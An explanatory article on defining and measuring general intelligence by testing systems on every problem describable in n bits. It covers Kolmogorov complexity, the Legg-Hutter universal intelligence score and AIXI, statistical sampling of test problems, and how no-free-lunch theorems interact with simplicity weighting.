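# Defining general intelligence by testing on all problems describable in n bits

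## What is a problem describable in n bits?

The n-bit test is a proposed way to define and measure general intelligence. It uses a formal language, an artificial language with exact rules for what every text in it means. The examiner takes every problem that the language can express in n bits (n zeros and ones) and scores a system on all of them, or on a large random sample if there are too many. Under this definition, a system is generally intelligent to the extent that it does well across the whole collection.

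The appeal of testing on all problems describable in n bits is that nobody picks the problems. Ordinary benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions in AI research, contain what their makers thought of or had to hand. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, found that the builders of language-model benchmarks relied entirely on datasets that were easy to get in 12.3% of cases, and partly in another 27.0%. Their review covered 445 articles, selected from 46,114, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures. A system can do well on such benchmarks by being good at whatever is convenient to collect. Also, as systems improve, their scores on expert-written benchmarks approach the maximum, and the replacement benchmarks leak into training data. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, therefore wants items that a program can generate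 on demand, with a difficulty fixed by how they are built.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, make the more basic objection that most tests of people, animals and machines have no formal notion of intelligence behind them. The ability therefore ends up being whatever the test measures, much as instrument makers built thermometers before anyone could say exactly what temperature was. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* (If Anyone Builds It), part of the online companion to a book on the dangers of AI, calls one mind more general than another if it can predict and steer in a wider range of environments, but acknowledges that it lacks a way to quantify environments that would make this definition formal.

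According to *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), the ideal benchmark would include all well-defined environments that one can evaluate in practice, and any narrower choice introduces a bias. That set is infinite, and one way to make it finite is to limit the length of each description in bits.

### Bits, programs and the shortest description

A bit is a choice between two options, written 0 or 1. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible strings, so two bits allow four strings, three bits allow eight, and n bits allow 2^n. Computers store all text as bits, including programs, so every program has a length in bits, and at most 2^n programs are n bits long.

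A string of bits means nothing without a computer or language to read it, called the reference machine. The examiner has to fix the reference machine before counting anything. A program's description length is then the number of bits in it.

The same object usually has many descriptions. For example, a string of a trillion zeros can be described by writing out every digit or by saying "print 0 a trillion times" (Legg and Hutter, 2007, *Universal Intelligence*). The second description needs about 40 bits for the number and a few more for the loop. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of its shortest description, meaning the shortest program p for which U(p) = x, where U(p) is what the reference machine U prints when it runs p. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. Even the digits of π contain very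 little information in this sense, because a short program can print them forever (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008, *Algorithmic Information Theory*). A long run of coin tosses almost always contains about one bit of information per toss.

K changes with the reference machine, though only by a limited amount. A worse defect is that no program can compute K for every string. One can find a short description and later a shorter one, but in general there is no way to be sure that no shorter one exists. The n-bit test avoids this difficulty at the start because it only requires counting the bits in a given program.

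### A language with 256 problems

A very small language shows how the pieces fit. Each description has eight bits: two for a start value from 0 to 3, three for a step from 0 to 7, and three for a modulus from 1 to 8. Counting terms from t = 0, the rule is

term t = (start + t × step) mod modulus,

where "mod" means the remainder after division. The examiner shows the first several terms and asks for the next.

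The string 01 011 100 encodes a start of 1, a step of 3 and a modulus of 5 (100 is binary for 4, and the language adds one to avoid division by 0). The sequence begins with 1 and 4. Adding 3 again gives 7, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The next terms are 0, 3 and 1, where the cycle starts again. A solver who sees 1, 4, 2, 0, 3 should answer 1.

The 256 descriptions produce only 112 distinct sequences, so there are far fewer problems than descriptions. With a modulus of 1, every remainder is 0 whatever the start and step, so 32 descriptions give an endless row of zeros. A modulus of 2 adds eight more descriptions of that sequence, a modulus of 3 adds six, the moduli from 4 to 7 add two each, and a modulus of 8 adds one, for a total of 55. The alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 has eight descriptions, and 3, 0, 5, 2, 7, 4, 1, 6 has only one.

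So an examiner who draws descriptions at random will set the all-zero sequence more than one time in five. No one put a preference for simple problems into the rules. It arises because a simple problem leaves some of the bits with nothing to do, and those bits can then take any value. (The best-known formal measure, the Legg-Hutter score, has a preference for simplicity on purpose.)

### What a universal language adds

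Every sequence in the toy language repeats in a cycle. Wider fields would allow longer cycles, but no width would produce the square numbers or the primes. A universal language doesn't have this limit. Grünwald and Vitányi call a general-purpose programming language universal if one can use it to build a universal Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer that can run every other computer's programs. Most programming languages in everyday use qualify. In a universal language, every sequence that a computer could generate has a description of some length, and raising n adds new kinds of problems as well as bigger versions of the old ones.

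In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) use a machine with a tape of bits and only five instructions: move left (`<`), move right (`>`), flip the current bit (`+`), and a pair of brackets (`[` and `]`) that repeat the instructions between them for as long as the current bit is 1. The four-instruction program `[>]+` moves right along a row of ones to the first zero and flips it. This adds one to a number written as a row of ones, for any row that fits on the tape. Without the brackets, a program would need a separate move for every 1 and would work for only one number.

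There are about 1.5 billion strings of up to 13 of these instructions, but most have brackets that don't pair up. Ozelim and Zenil enumerated all 86 million that do, which amounts to a full list of the programs that can be written for this machine in about 30 bits. In a language with a grammar, then, the number of problems describable in n bits can be far lower than 2^n. Ozelim and Zenil had to stop every run after 1,024 steps because some programs never halt. For example, `+[]` loops forever when started on a 0.

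As in the toy language, the outputs here contain too many zeros. The blank part of the tape is all zeros, so zeros are easy to produce, and when short programs are weighted more heavily, an output begins with a 1 only 27.8% of the time. To cancel this bias, Ozelim and Zenil pair each task with a copy that has the zeros and ones swapped.

### Generators, checkers and functions

The phrase "n-bit problem" can mean at least three things, and the number of problems depends enormously on which one is intended.

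In a generator problem, the n bits are a program. The solver sees only the program's output and has to work out how it continues. The toy sequences are generator problems, and so are the letter series that Dowe and Hernández-Orallo reproduce from an earlier test. One of the easier series is a, d, g, j, which continues with m. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which continues with g because it interleaves two series, one going backwards through the alphabet and the other forwards two letters at a time.

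The hidden program can also respond to the solver. Legg and Hutter call such a program an environment: it takes in the solver's actions and returns observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the solver can choose up or down, and it gets a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. The solver isn't told that the best policy is to alternate. Legg and Hutter want the space of environments to be as large as possible because they are trying to capture breadth. They include only environments that a computer can run, because otherwise no computer could give the test.

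In a checker problem, the n bits specify a goal, and the solver can read all of them. *Mathematical definition of "intelligence" (abbreviated version)* (Smith, 2006) describes an intelligence test made of two programs, one that generates problems and one that scores the answers. Both problems and answers are strings of bits. *POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) describes a problem solver that invents its own training tasks. Each task is a string containing an identifier and a procedure for deciding whether the solver has succeeded, and the pool of tasks may be the infinite set of all computable task descriptions.

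The simplest version is in *Programming Puzzles* (Schuster, Kalyan and colleagues, 2021), where a puzzle is a short Python program and the goal is to find an input that makes it return True. In one easy puzzle, the input must be a string that gives "Hello world" when reversed and joined to "world". In another, it must be a divisor of a 60-digit number. That number alone takes up nearly 200 bits, since any data in a problem counts towards its length.

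Short problems in this format can be hard. In one puzzle, the solver must find text that evaluates to itself. The puzzle is 34 characters long, or 272 bits at eight bits a character. The researchers' own answer was 88 characters long, and the language model GPT-3 found one with five characters. In another puzzle, the solver must find a new cycle in the process that halves each even number and replaces each odd number with three times that number plus one. Such a cycle would refute the Collatz conjecture, which was still open when the puzzles were published, so the puzzle has no answer if the conjecture is true. Schuster and colleagues took their 397 problems from Wikipedia, programming contests and similar sources, so their dataset is not an n-bit test. An n-bit test in the same format would include every checker of the chosen length, most of which no person would think of writing.

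The last meaning differs in kind from the others because n is the length of the input, and the problem is to learn a function that answers yes or no to every n-bit string. There are 2^n possible inputs, and each can have either answer, so there are 2^(2^n) possible functions. For n = 5, that is about 4.3 billion.

| n | Descriptions of n bits | Yes/no functions of n-bit inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |
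| 8 | 256 | about 10^77 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | a number with 315,653 digits |
| 300 | about 2 × 10^90 | a number whose count of digits is itself 90 digits long |

The n-bit test uses generators and checkers rather than the set of all functions, where n measures only the length of a question, not how many bits it takes to specify the problem. A system could attempt all 256 problems of the toy language in an afternoon, and a computer could run a 20-bit test without much difficulty. At 300 bits, which is less than 40 characters of ordinary computer text, sampling is the only option.

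### Why most strings cannot be shortened

A counting argument shows how rare the problems in such a test are. There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits. Shortening one of them by more than ten bits requires a program of nine bits or fewer that prints it. There are only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 such programs (the 1 is the empty program), and each prints at most one string. So at least 1,047,553 of the strings cannot be shortened that much, and fewer than one in a thousand can. The argument works for any choice of machine. In the general form that Grünwald and Vitányi give, less than a fraction 2^-k of the strings of any given length can be shortened by more than k bits.

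If an examiner drew 100-bit sequences at random instead of generating them with short programs, nearly all of them would be noise, with no rule to find and no way to predict the next bit better than by guessing. Programs of 20 bits can generate only about a million of those sequences, or roughly one in 10^24, and each of these has a pattern because a short program produces it. Most yes/no functions of five-bit inputs also lack a short description. Each function is a table of 32 answers, and fewer than one in a thousand of these tables can be described in 21 bits or less.

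Descriptions are strings too, so the argument applies to them as well, and most n-bit programs cannot be shortened as texts. The problems they pose may still be very simple. In the toy language, 11 101 000 stands for a start of 3, a step of 5 and a modulus of 1, and it produces only zeros because the modulus makes the other five bits irrelevant. In a 300-bit program, 290 bits may encode instructions that never run. The length of a randomly drawn description therefore sets an upper limit on the problem's complexity, which may be far lower.

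## How do scores on all such problems become one number?

An examiner with a finite list of problems can score a system on each one and take the average. That would work for the toy language with its 256 descriptions. But a universal language has no longest program, so without a limit on n the list of problems is infinite. A plain average gives every problem the same weight, and on an infinite list equal weights, however small, would add up to infinity, so some problems have to count more than others.

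The best-known way to set the weights is the Legg-Hutter score, which the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter developed in the 2000s. It is the reward a system can expect to earn, added up over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting more. Testing the system on problems described by random n-bit strings gives almost the same result.

### From some 70 definitions to one sentence

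*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 18 definitions from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers, including Legg and Hutter themselves. H. Woodrow called intelligence the capacity to acquire capacity, and E. Boring called it whatever intelligence tests measure, but many of the definitions share three features. Intelligence belongs to an agent (a person, animal or program that chooses actions) dealing with its surroundings, it involves success at some goal, and it includes coping when the goal or the surroundings change. Legg and Hutter combine these features in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

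Legg and Hutter leave learning, planning and abstract thought out of the sentence because they treat these as means to an end. An agent without these abilities would fail in many environments and score badly anyway. They also leave out efficiency, although several definitions in their collection require it. Ray Kurzweil, for example, defines intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time. Legg and Hutter object that nobody would call a rat with human powers of learning more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. The choice matters because the agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score needs unlimited computing power, which wouldn't count in its favor under a definition like Kurzweil's.

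### Measuring success in one environment

Legg and Hutter use the standard set-up of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, to make "achieve goals" precise. The agent and the environment take turns, and each cycle consists of an observation, a reward and an action.

The agent learns what its goal is from rewards. Explaining the goal in words would exclude dogs and most programs, so Legg and Hutter use rewards the way an animal trainer uses treats. Each reward is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. What earns a reward depends on the environment, so the same set-up can describe a game of chess, a puzzle or a maze.

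In the Two Coins Game, the environment tosses two coins in each cycle, and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. A correct guess earns a dollar. If the coins are fair, one head comes up half the time, and zero and two heads each come up a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, another guess may be better, but the agent can discover this only by watching the results.

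In the formal version, the agent is a rule, written π, that assigns a probability to each possible next action based on everything that has happened so far. The environment is a similar rule, written μ, for the next observation and reward. Neither rule implies anything about how the agent works internally.

If rewards are simply added up over time, the ranking of agents can depend on how long the test runs. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent has about 90 and the second has 36. After 1,000 cycles the second is ahead, with 936 against about 900. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards, but this requires choosing a discount rate. At 5% per cycle, a reward of 0.7 that is ten cycles away counts as 0.42, and an agent has little reason to plan more than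 about 20 cycles ahead. Whatever rate is chosen, some tasks require planning further ahead than it encourages.

Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition without an adjustable setting. They therefore admit only environments in which the rewards can never add up to more than 1. The agent's value in an environment is then simply its expected total reward:

V(π, μ) = the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …, which is at most 1.

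Another of their examples is a playground slide. An agent that rests at the bottom in cycle k earns 2^-(k+4). An agent that climbs earns nothing in that cycle, but it slides down in the next one and earns 2^-k, where k is the number of the sliding cycle. An agent that always rests collects 1/32 + 1/64 + 1/128 + … = 1/16, while one that alternates between climbing and sliding collects 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. So V is more than five times as high for the agent that gives up a small reward now for a larger one later. Someone still had to decide how much early rewards matter compared with late ones, but that decision is built into the environment, where rewards halve every cycle, instead of the formula.

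### Weighting the environments

The "wide range of environments" consists of every environment that a computer can simulate, including random ones. A random environment qualifies if a program can compute the probability of each outcome. Fair coin tosses therefore qualify, although no program can predict them. The environments can be arbitrarily complex. Legg and Hutter point out that physicists know of no law of nature that a computer couldn't simulate in this sense, so the real world may well be one of these environments.

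Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests already depend on this principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58. An examiner marks 58 wrong only because the rule behind it is much more complicated. Legg and Hutter want agents that prefer simple explanations to score higher on average, so they give simpler environments more weight. They measure an environment's complexity by the length of its shortest description, K(μ), and halve the weight for each extra bit.

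The Legg-Hutter score of an agent π is therefore

Υ(π) = Σ 2^-K(μ) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

- Υ (the Greek capital letter upsilon) is the score.
- π is the agent.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, and μ is one of them.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, and 2^-K(μ) is its weight.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ.
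- Σ means that one adds up the results for all the environments.

The weights add up to no more than 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1. Perfect performance adds at most 1/1,024 to the score in an environment with a complexity of 10 bits, and about a millionth in one with a complexity of 20 bits.

The weight depends on the environment's complexity, which isn't the same as its difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe an extremely intricate environment that pays the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so every agent gets a perfect score even though none could predict what it will see next. This environment has a tiny weight because it takes many bits to describe.

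*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the argument from Occam's razor as a basis for defining intelligence. Part of the weighting can be justified without that argument. If the weights have a finite total, some finite group of environments must hold at least 99% of it. That group has a most complex member, and all the environments more complex than that one share at most 1% of the total. So every possible weighting gives little weight to very complex environments. But Occam's razor or some other argument is still needed to justify making the weight fall from the simplest environment onward, or halve with each bit.

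### What Legg and Hutter claimed for the score

Legg and Hutter check the formula against a series of agents whose order seems obvious. The lowest acts at random. The next keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, takes the most promising action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. An agent that also remembers the previous cycle can learn to alternate between two actions, which the simple table-based agent can't. One that considers the sum of the next two rewards when choosing an action will learn to climb the slide. Legg and Hutter argue that the score rises at each step because each agent can exploit every regularity the previous one could, plus others. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, ranks below the simple table-based agent because it can only play chess.

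These are arguments about what happens in most environments. Nobody could compute the scores, since K is uncomputable. Legg and Hutter admit that they don't know how well a person would do. Much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses, and they think some learning algorithms might score higher than a person.

The claimed advantages of the Legg-Hutter score come mostly from defining intelligence mathematically rather than by reference to people. The definition is a formula, so there is little room to argue about what it means. It doesn't refer to any culture or species, although the choice of reference machine can still favour some agents over others. An IQ is a person's standing relative to other people, whereas an agent's Legg-Hutter score doesn't depend on what other agents can do. The score is also continuous. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation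 of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, contrast it with the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. A machine either passes or fails that test, so the result does little to help researchers judge small improvements.

The score is still used as a theoretical yardstick. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use it to give some grounding to the terms "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence". Because the scale is continuous, they see no need to fix the exact score at which one becomes the other. They don't mean the score literally, and they acknowledge that the set of all computable tasks may be too broad for comparisons with people. One could restrict the set to tasks that interest people now or will in the future, or give those tasks more weight, but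 restricting it would invalidate many of the theorems about the highest-scoring agent.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

That agent is AIXI, which Hutter defined in 2000. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, presents it as an agent that considers every possible program for its environment. In each cycle, AIXI does the following:

1. It takes all the programs that would have produced exactly the observations and rewards it has received so far, given its own past actions.
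2. It gives each of these programs the weight 2^-L, where L is the program's length in bits.
3. For every plan of future action, it works out the total reward that the plan would earn under each program, and takes the weighted average.
4. It carries out the first action of the best plan, sees what happens, and drops the programs that predicted something else.

Suppose only two programs remain and AIXI has one action to go. Under an 11-bit program, the left button gives a reward of 0.1 and the right button gives none. Under a 14-bit program, the right button gives 0.1 and the left gives none. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so AIXI presses left. If the right button instead gave 0.9 under the longer program, its weighted reward would be 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, against 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 for the left button, and AIXI would press right.

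No computer can run this procedure, because there are infinitely many programs and some of them never finish. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) calls AIXI more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm. A computer can approximate AIXI's choices better and better, but there is never a guarantee that the current answer is final.

AIXI gets the top score by construction. AIXI came first, and Hutter then ordered agents by the reward they can expect under AIXI's own weights. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, describes the score as another way of characterising that ordering. AIXI's top score is therefore not a discovery about intelligence, and whether AIXI deserves the name "most intelligent agent" depends on whether the formula captures intelligence.

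AIXI also has the highest score only on average. Hutter gives the example of two environments in which the agent's first action sends it either to heaven, where it receives the maximum reward forever, or to hell, where it receives nothing. The action that leads to heaven in one environment leads to hell in the other. No agent, including AIXI, can be sure of doing well if it doesn't know which environment it is in. Hutter did prove that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. He regards this as a minimum requirement for an optimal agent.

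AIXI may never learn to act optimally if its weights are badly chosen, though making it explore more can help. This qualifies Legg and Hutter's 2007 claim that AIXI converges to optimal behaviour wherever a general agent can. Researchers had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that the conjecture turned out to be false. AIXI still ranks at the top of the scale, because the score is an average and AIXI maximises that average for its own reference machine.

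AIXI starts out knowing nothing about its environment, whereas a language model has already learned from a vast amount of text. Genewein and colleagues therefore argue that AIXI should be compared with a model's architecture and training method. To compare AIXI with a trained model, one would first have to give AIXI the same training data.

### Why random strings already favour simple problems

The Legg-Hutter score has a weight for each environment, whereas an n-bit test weights all n-bit strings equally. The two methods largely agree if the reference machine reads a string from left to right and stops as soon as it has a complete program, so that later bits make no difference.

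Consider a program of length L. The strings that run it are those that start with its L bits, and the other n − L bits can be anything. There are 2^(n−L) such strings out of 2^n, so the program's share of the test is

2^(n−L) / 2^n = 2^-L.

This is the simplicity weighting, and n cancels out. An examiner who weights all strings equally therefore gives each program the same weight as Legg and Hutter would, except that programs longer than n bits don't fit and get zero weight. In the toy language, for example, only three bits matter when the modulus is 1, and such descriptions make up 2^-3, or one in eight, of the total.

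The same reasoning explains why the weights can't add up to more than 1. The machine stops reading at the end of the first complete program, so a string of n bits can start with at most one complete program, and no string is counted twice. Solomonoff used the idea decades before Legg and Hutter. Hutter recounts that Solomonoff defined the probability of a sequence as the chance that a universal machine will print it when coin tosses supply the program.

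The weights don't match the formula exactly, because several programs may produce the same environment. In a test on strings, the shares of all these programs add up, whereas Legg and Hutter count only the shortest one. The shortest program still makes the largest single contribution, so simple environments have large weights either way.

An examiner could instead list all the distinct problems that fit into n bits and count each once. This gives a very different test, though it sounds just as fair. For example, in one possible language, the first four bits of a program give the number of bits that follow, from 0 to 15, so programs are 4 to 19 bits long. Suppose that n is 19 and that each of the 65,535 programs poses a different problem.

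| Program length (bits) | Number of programs | Share of each program if all strings count equally | Share of all programs of this length if all strings count equally | Share of all programs of this length if each problem counts once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 in 16 | 6.25% | 0.0015% |
| 9 | 32 | 1 in 512 | 6.25% | 0.05% |
| 14 | 1,024 | 1 in 16,384 | 6.25% | 1.6% |
| 18 | 16,384 | 1 in 262,144 | 6.25% | 25% |
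| 19 | 32,768 | 1 in 524,288 | 6.25% | 50% |

When strings are weighted equally, each program length has the same total weight, because longer programs are more numerous but each weighs less. When each problem counts once, half of the test consists of problems of the maximum length, and almost 97% comes from the five greatest lengths. Other languages would give different figures, but as long as the number of problems roughly doubles with each bit, most problems will be close to the maximum length.

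The choice between weighting every n-bit string equally and counting each problem once also affects what happens as n grows. If strings have equal weight, each program keeps the same share of the score however large n is, and longer programs can only divide what is left, so the score must eventually settle down. If each problem counts once, every extra bit adds about as many new problems as there were before, so the score may keep changing. Weighting strings equally is also easier in practice, because the examiner only has to draw random bits. To count each problem once, the examiner would have to recognise when two programs pose the same problem, and no algorithm can do that in every case.

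Legg and Veness base the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, their practical version of the score, on this fact. They generate random bits until a program is complete, test the agent on it, and take the unweighted average of the results over many such programs. In 2007 Legg and Hutter had suggested drawing programs at random and then weighting each result by the program's length. If the programs are drawn bit by bit, weighting the results again would count a program of length L as 4^-L instead of 2^-L.

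### How a sample can stand in for the whole

An examiner can try only a tiny fraction of the strings in a 300-bit test, but can still estimate a system's score from a random sample. If the system would solve some fixed proportion of all the problems, each randomly drawn problem has exactly that probability of being one it can solve, just as each person in an opinion poll has a fixed chance of supporting a given party. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how many problems the examiner draws and hardly at all on how many there are.

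A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number. For N independent draws with scores between 0 and 1, the chance that the sample average is off by ε or more is at most 2 × e^(−2Nε²), where e is about 2.718. To be within one percentage point with 95% confidence, the examiner sets ε to 0.01 and the chance of a larger error to 0.05:

N = ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,450.

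This formula does not include n, so about 18,450 problems are enough for both a 20-bit test, where they are less than 2% of the strings, and a 300-bit test, where they are about one string in 10^86. Making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many problems. A margin of five points needs 738 problems, and a margin of a tenth of a point needs more than 1.8 million.

*The IQ of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes a similar plan with 1,000 randomly chosen worlds, and notes that a different selection would give the same program a different IQ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the margin for 1,000 draws is about 4.3 points. The paper proposes choosing the 1,000 worlds once and using them for every candidate. This makes the result repeatable and the comparison between candidates fairer, but developers could then tune their systems to those worlds. Drawing a new sample each time avoids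 this but adds some random variation to the scores.

The calculation also assumes that the system treats each problem separately. A system that remembers earlier problems may improve during the test, in which case it has no fixed success rate to estimate. Legg and Hutter similarly warned that if the examiner runs the programs in order from short to long without resetting the agent each time, the agent might learn the order and anticipate the next environment.

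A sample can't show that a system solves everything. Suppose a system solves 300 random problems in a row. If it failed on 1% of all problems, the probability of such a run would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The examiner can therefore be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Even 18,450 successes in a row would only lower that limit to about 0.016%. The system could then still fail on about 170 strings in a 20-bit test, and on more than 10^86 in a 300-bit test. The examiner also can't count on meeting any particular problem. If only one program poses it and that program is 100 bits long, it will come up about once in 10^30 draws.

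## Can any system do well on every problem?

No system can do well on literally every problem, as Hutter's example of heaven and hell showed. The no-free-lunch theorems, which critics of the idea of general intelligence often cite, show that every method has the same average score if all possible functions count equally, so the cleverest system does no better than one that guesses. But an n-bit test can give very little weight to nearly all functions, because they lack a short description, so the theorems don't settle whether a system can do well on such a test. How much this weighting helps a system depends on the kind of problem.

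### Sixteen functions and one guess

David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known no-free-lunch theorem in 1997. It concerns search problems, in which a solver looks for the input that gives an unknown function its highest value. The solver can learn about the function only by trying inputs one at a time, without repeats. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) explain in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* that no search method beats trying inputs at random when results are averaged uniformly over all functions from the given inputs to the given outputs. A program that always moves towards higher values finds the peak no sooner, on average, than one that always moves towards lower values.

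A similar theorem about learning is easy to prove in a small case. A yes/no function of two bits outputs 0 or 1 for each of the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, so there are 16 such functions. A learner sees the outputs for the first three inputs and has to guess the fourth. The table lists all 16 functions, grouped by the three outputs the learner sees.

| Outputs for 00, 01 and 10 | Function that gives 0 for 11 | Function that gives 1 for 11 |
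|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | always 0 | 1 only if both bits are 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 only for 10 | copies the first bit |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 only for 01 | copies the second bit |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 if the bits differ | 1 if at least one bit is 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 only for 00 | 1 if the bits are equal |
| 1, 0, 1 | reverses the second bit | 0 only for 01 |
| 1, 1, 0 | reverses the first bit | 0 only for 10 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 only if both bits are 1 | always 1 |

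The two functions in each row look identical to the learner, so any fixed rule makes the same guess for both and is right for exactly one. Over eight rows, every rule is therefore right exactly 8 times out of 16. A learner that guesses the output it has seen more often scores 8, and so does one that always guesses the opposite.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, prove the general case. If there are k possible answers and all functions count equally, every learner gets an average of (k − 1)/k of its guesses wrong, which is half for yes/no questions and 90% when there are ten possible answers. More training data doesn't help, because the examples a learner has seen give no information about the ones it hasn't. Lattimore and Hutter point out that counting all functions equally is a strange assumption, since it makes a green sky tomorrow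 just as likely as a blue one, even if the sky has been blue for the last thousand years.

*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) puts the theorems in a more general form. A learner's expected performance is the sum of its performance on each function, weighted by the probability of meeting that function. A learner therefore does well to the extent that it is good at the functions it is likely to meet. The no-free-lunch result is the special case in which all functions are equally likely, so a learner gains no advantage from being better at some functions than at others.

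### Environments that never repeat a state

The same thing can happen with the Legg-Hutter score, which measures agents that act rather than learners that guess a missing output. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, replaces the infinite set of programs with finite-state machines. Each machine has a fixed number of states, and its current state and the agent's action together determine the next state, the observation and the reward. Hibbard gives equal weight to all machines with the same number of states and admits only those that never return to a state they have left. Every agent then gets the same score, which is the average of the possible rewards. If the only rewards are 0 and 1, the best possible learner and an agent that acts at random both score 0.5.

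The proof again works by pairing machines. Suppose one machine gives a reward of 1 for pressing left in its fifth state, and another is identical except that the same action earns 0. Until the agent reaches the fifth state, it can't tell the two machines apart, so it behaves the same way in both. If it then presses left, it earns 1 in one machine and 0 in the other, for an average of 0.5. It will never be in that state again, so it can't use what it has learned. The same argument applies to every other state and action.

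Hibbard argues that the physical universe as a whole obeys the ban on repeated states, because the second law of thermodynamics implies that some irreversible process is always going on somewhere. People can still learn because new situations resemble old ones and tend to turn out similarly. In Hibbard's collection of machines, however, the agent can't use the reward in one state to predict the reward in another. He concludes that a useful measure has to weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past. He proposes writing environments in an ordinary programming language with numbers and setting a minimum and a maximum program length, which comes close to an n-bit test.

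Hibbard also questions simplicity weighting. In the Legg-Hutter score, programs serve as the test problems, and longer programs pose harder problems, so arguably they should count for more. The usual reason for preferring short programs, that simpler explanations are better, applies to programs offered as answers. Giving harder problems more weight could also help an examiner tell strong systems apart, but only up to a point. Lattimore and Hutter note that almost all functions are random, so a test that favours the most complex functions is hardly different from one that treats all functions equally, and every system scores about the same on such a test.

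### Why short descriptions break the tie

Everitt and colleagues take the exact condition for the no-free-lunch theorem for search from Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint. All search methods perform equally well by every measure if and only if rearranging a function's outputs never changes its probability. For example, a function that is 0 everywhere except for a 1 at the first input must be exactly as likely as one whose only 1 is at the 700,001st input.

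Simplicity weighting violates this condition. The first function has a short description however many inputs there are, while the second needs extra bits to specify where the 1 is. Everitt and colleagues prove that with about a million inputs, at least one position of the 1 requires a description of 19 bits or more. If the function with its 1 at the first input takes nine bits, it has at least 1,024 times the weight of that other function. A search method that tries the first input early can exploit the difference.

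The toy language of start, step and modulus shows the same thing for sequences. If the test is limited to sequences with an eight-bit description in this language, a solver that has seen 1, 4 and 2 can be certain that the next term is 0, because the sequence can go up by 3 and then down by 2 only if the modulus is 5. Among all sequences of digits from 0 to 7, each of the eight digits follows 1, 4, 2 equally often, so any guess is right one time in eight.

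An examiner could still make the theorem apply by accident, depending on how they count the problems. Suppose each description is a 300-bit program that prints a 100-bit sequence, and the solver has to predict the last bit. A 300-bit program has room to contain any 100-bit sequence and print it, so every possible sequence has a description. If the examiner counts each distinct sequence once, the test consists of all 100-bit sequences in equal numbers, and no system can do better than guess. If the examiner instead draws 300-bit programs at random, sequences with short programs come up much more often, and a system that looks for patterns has an advantage.

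Real learning systems do favour simple functions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) examines yes/no functions of seven bits. Averaged over all 2^128 of them, any learner is wrong half the time on inputs it hasn't seen. But neural networks do better than chance when the function is simple, as does an idealised learner that considers only functions up to a certain complexity. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, that neural networks suit this structure, and that the no free lunch theorems may therefore not limit machine learning in practice. This doesn't guarantee a good result on an n-bit test, because the structure in short programs needn't be the kind found in photographs or English text.

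### How large is the advantage?

Breaking the tie proves only that some systems can do better than others. Lattimore and Hutter first show that, when random programs generate the functions, some learner is wrong less than half the time on yes/no questions. Their learner looks at all but a fixed number of a function's outputs. If every output it has seen is 1, it guesses 1 for the rest. This works because the function that is always 1 has a simple description and keeps a fixed share of the weight however many inputs there are. They call this result "extremely weak", since an error rate of 49.999% would satisfy it.

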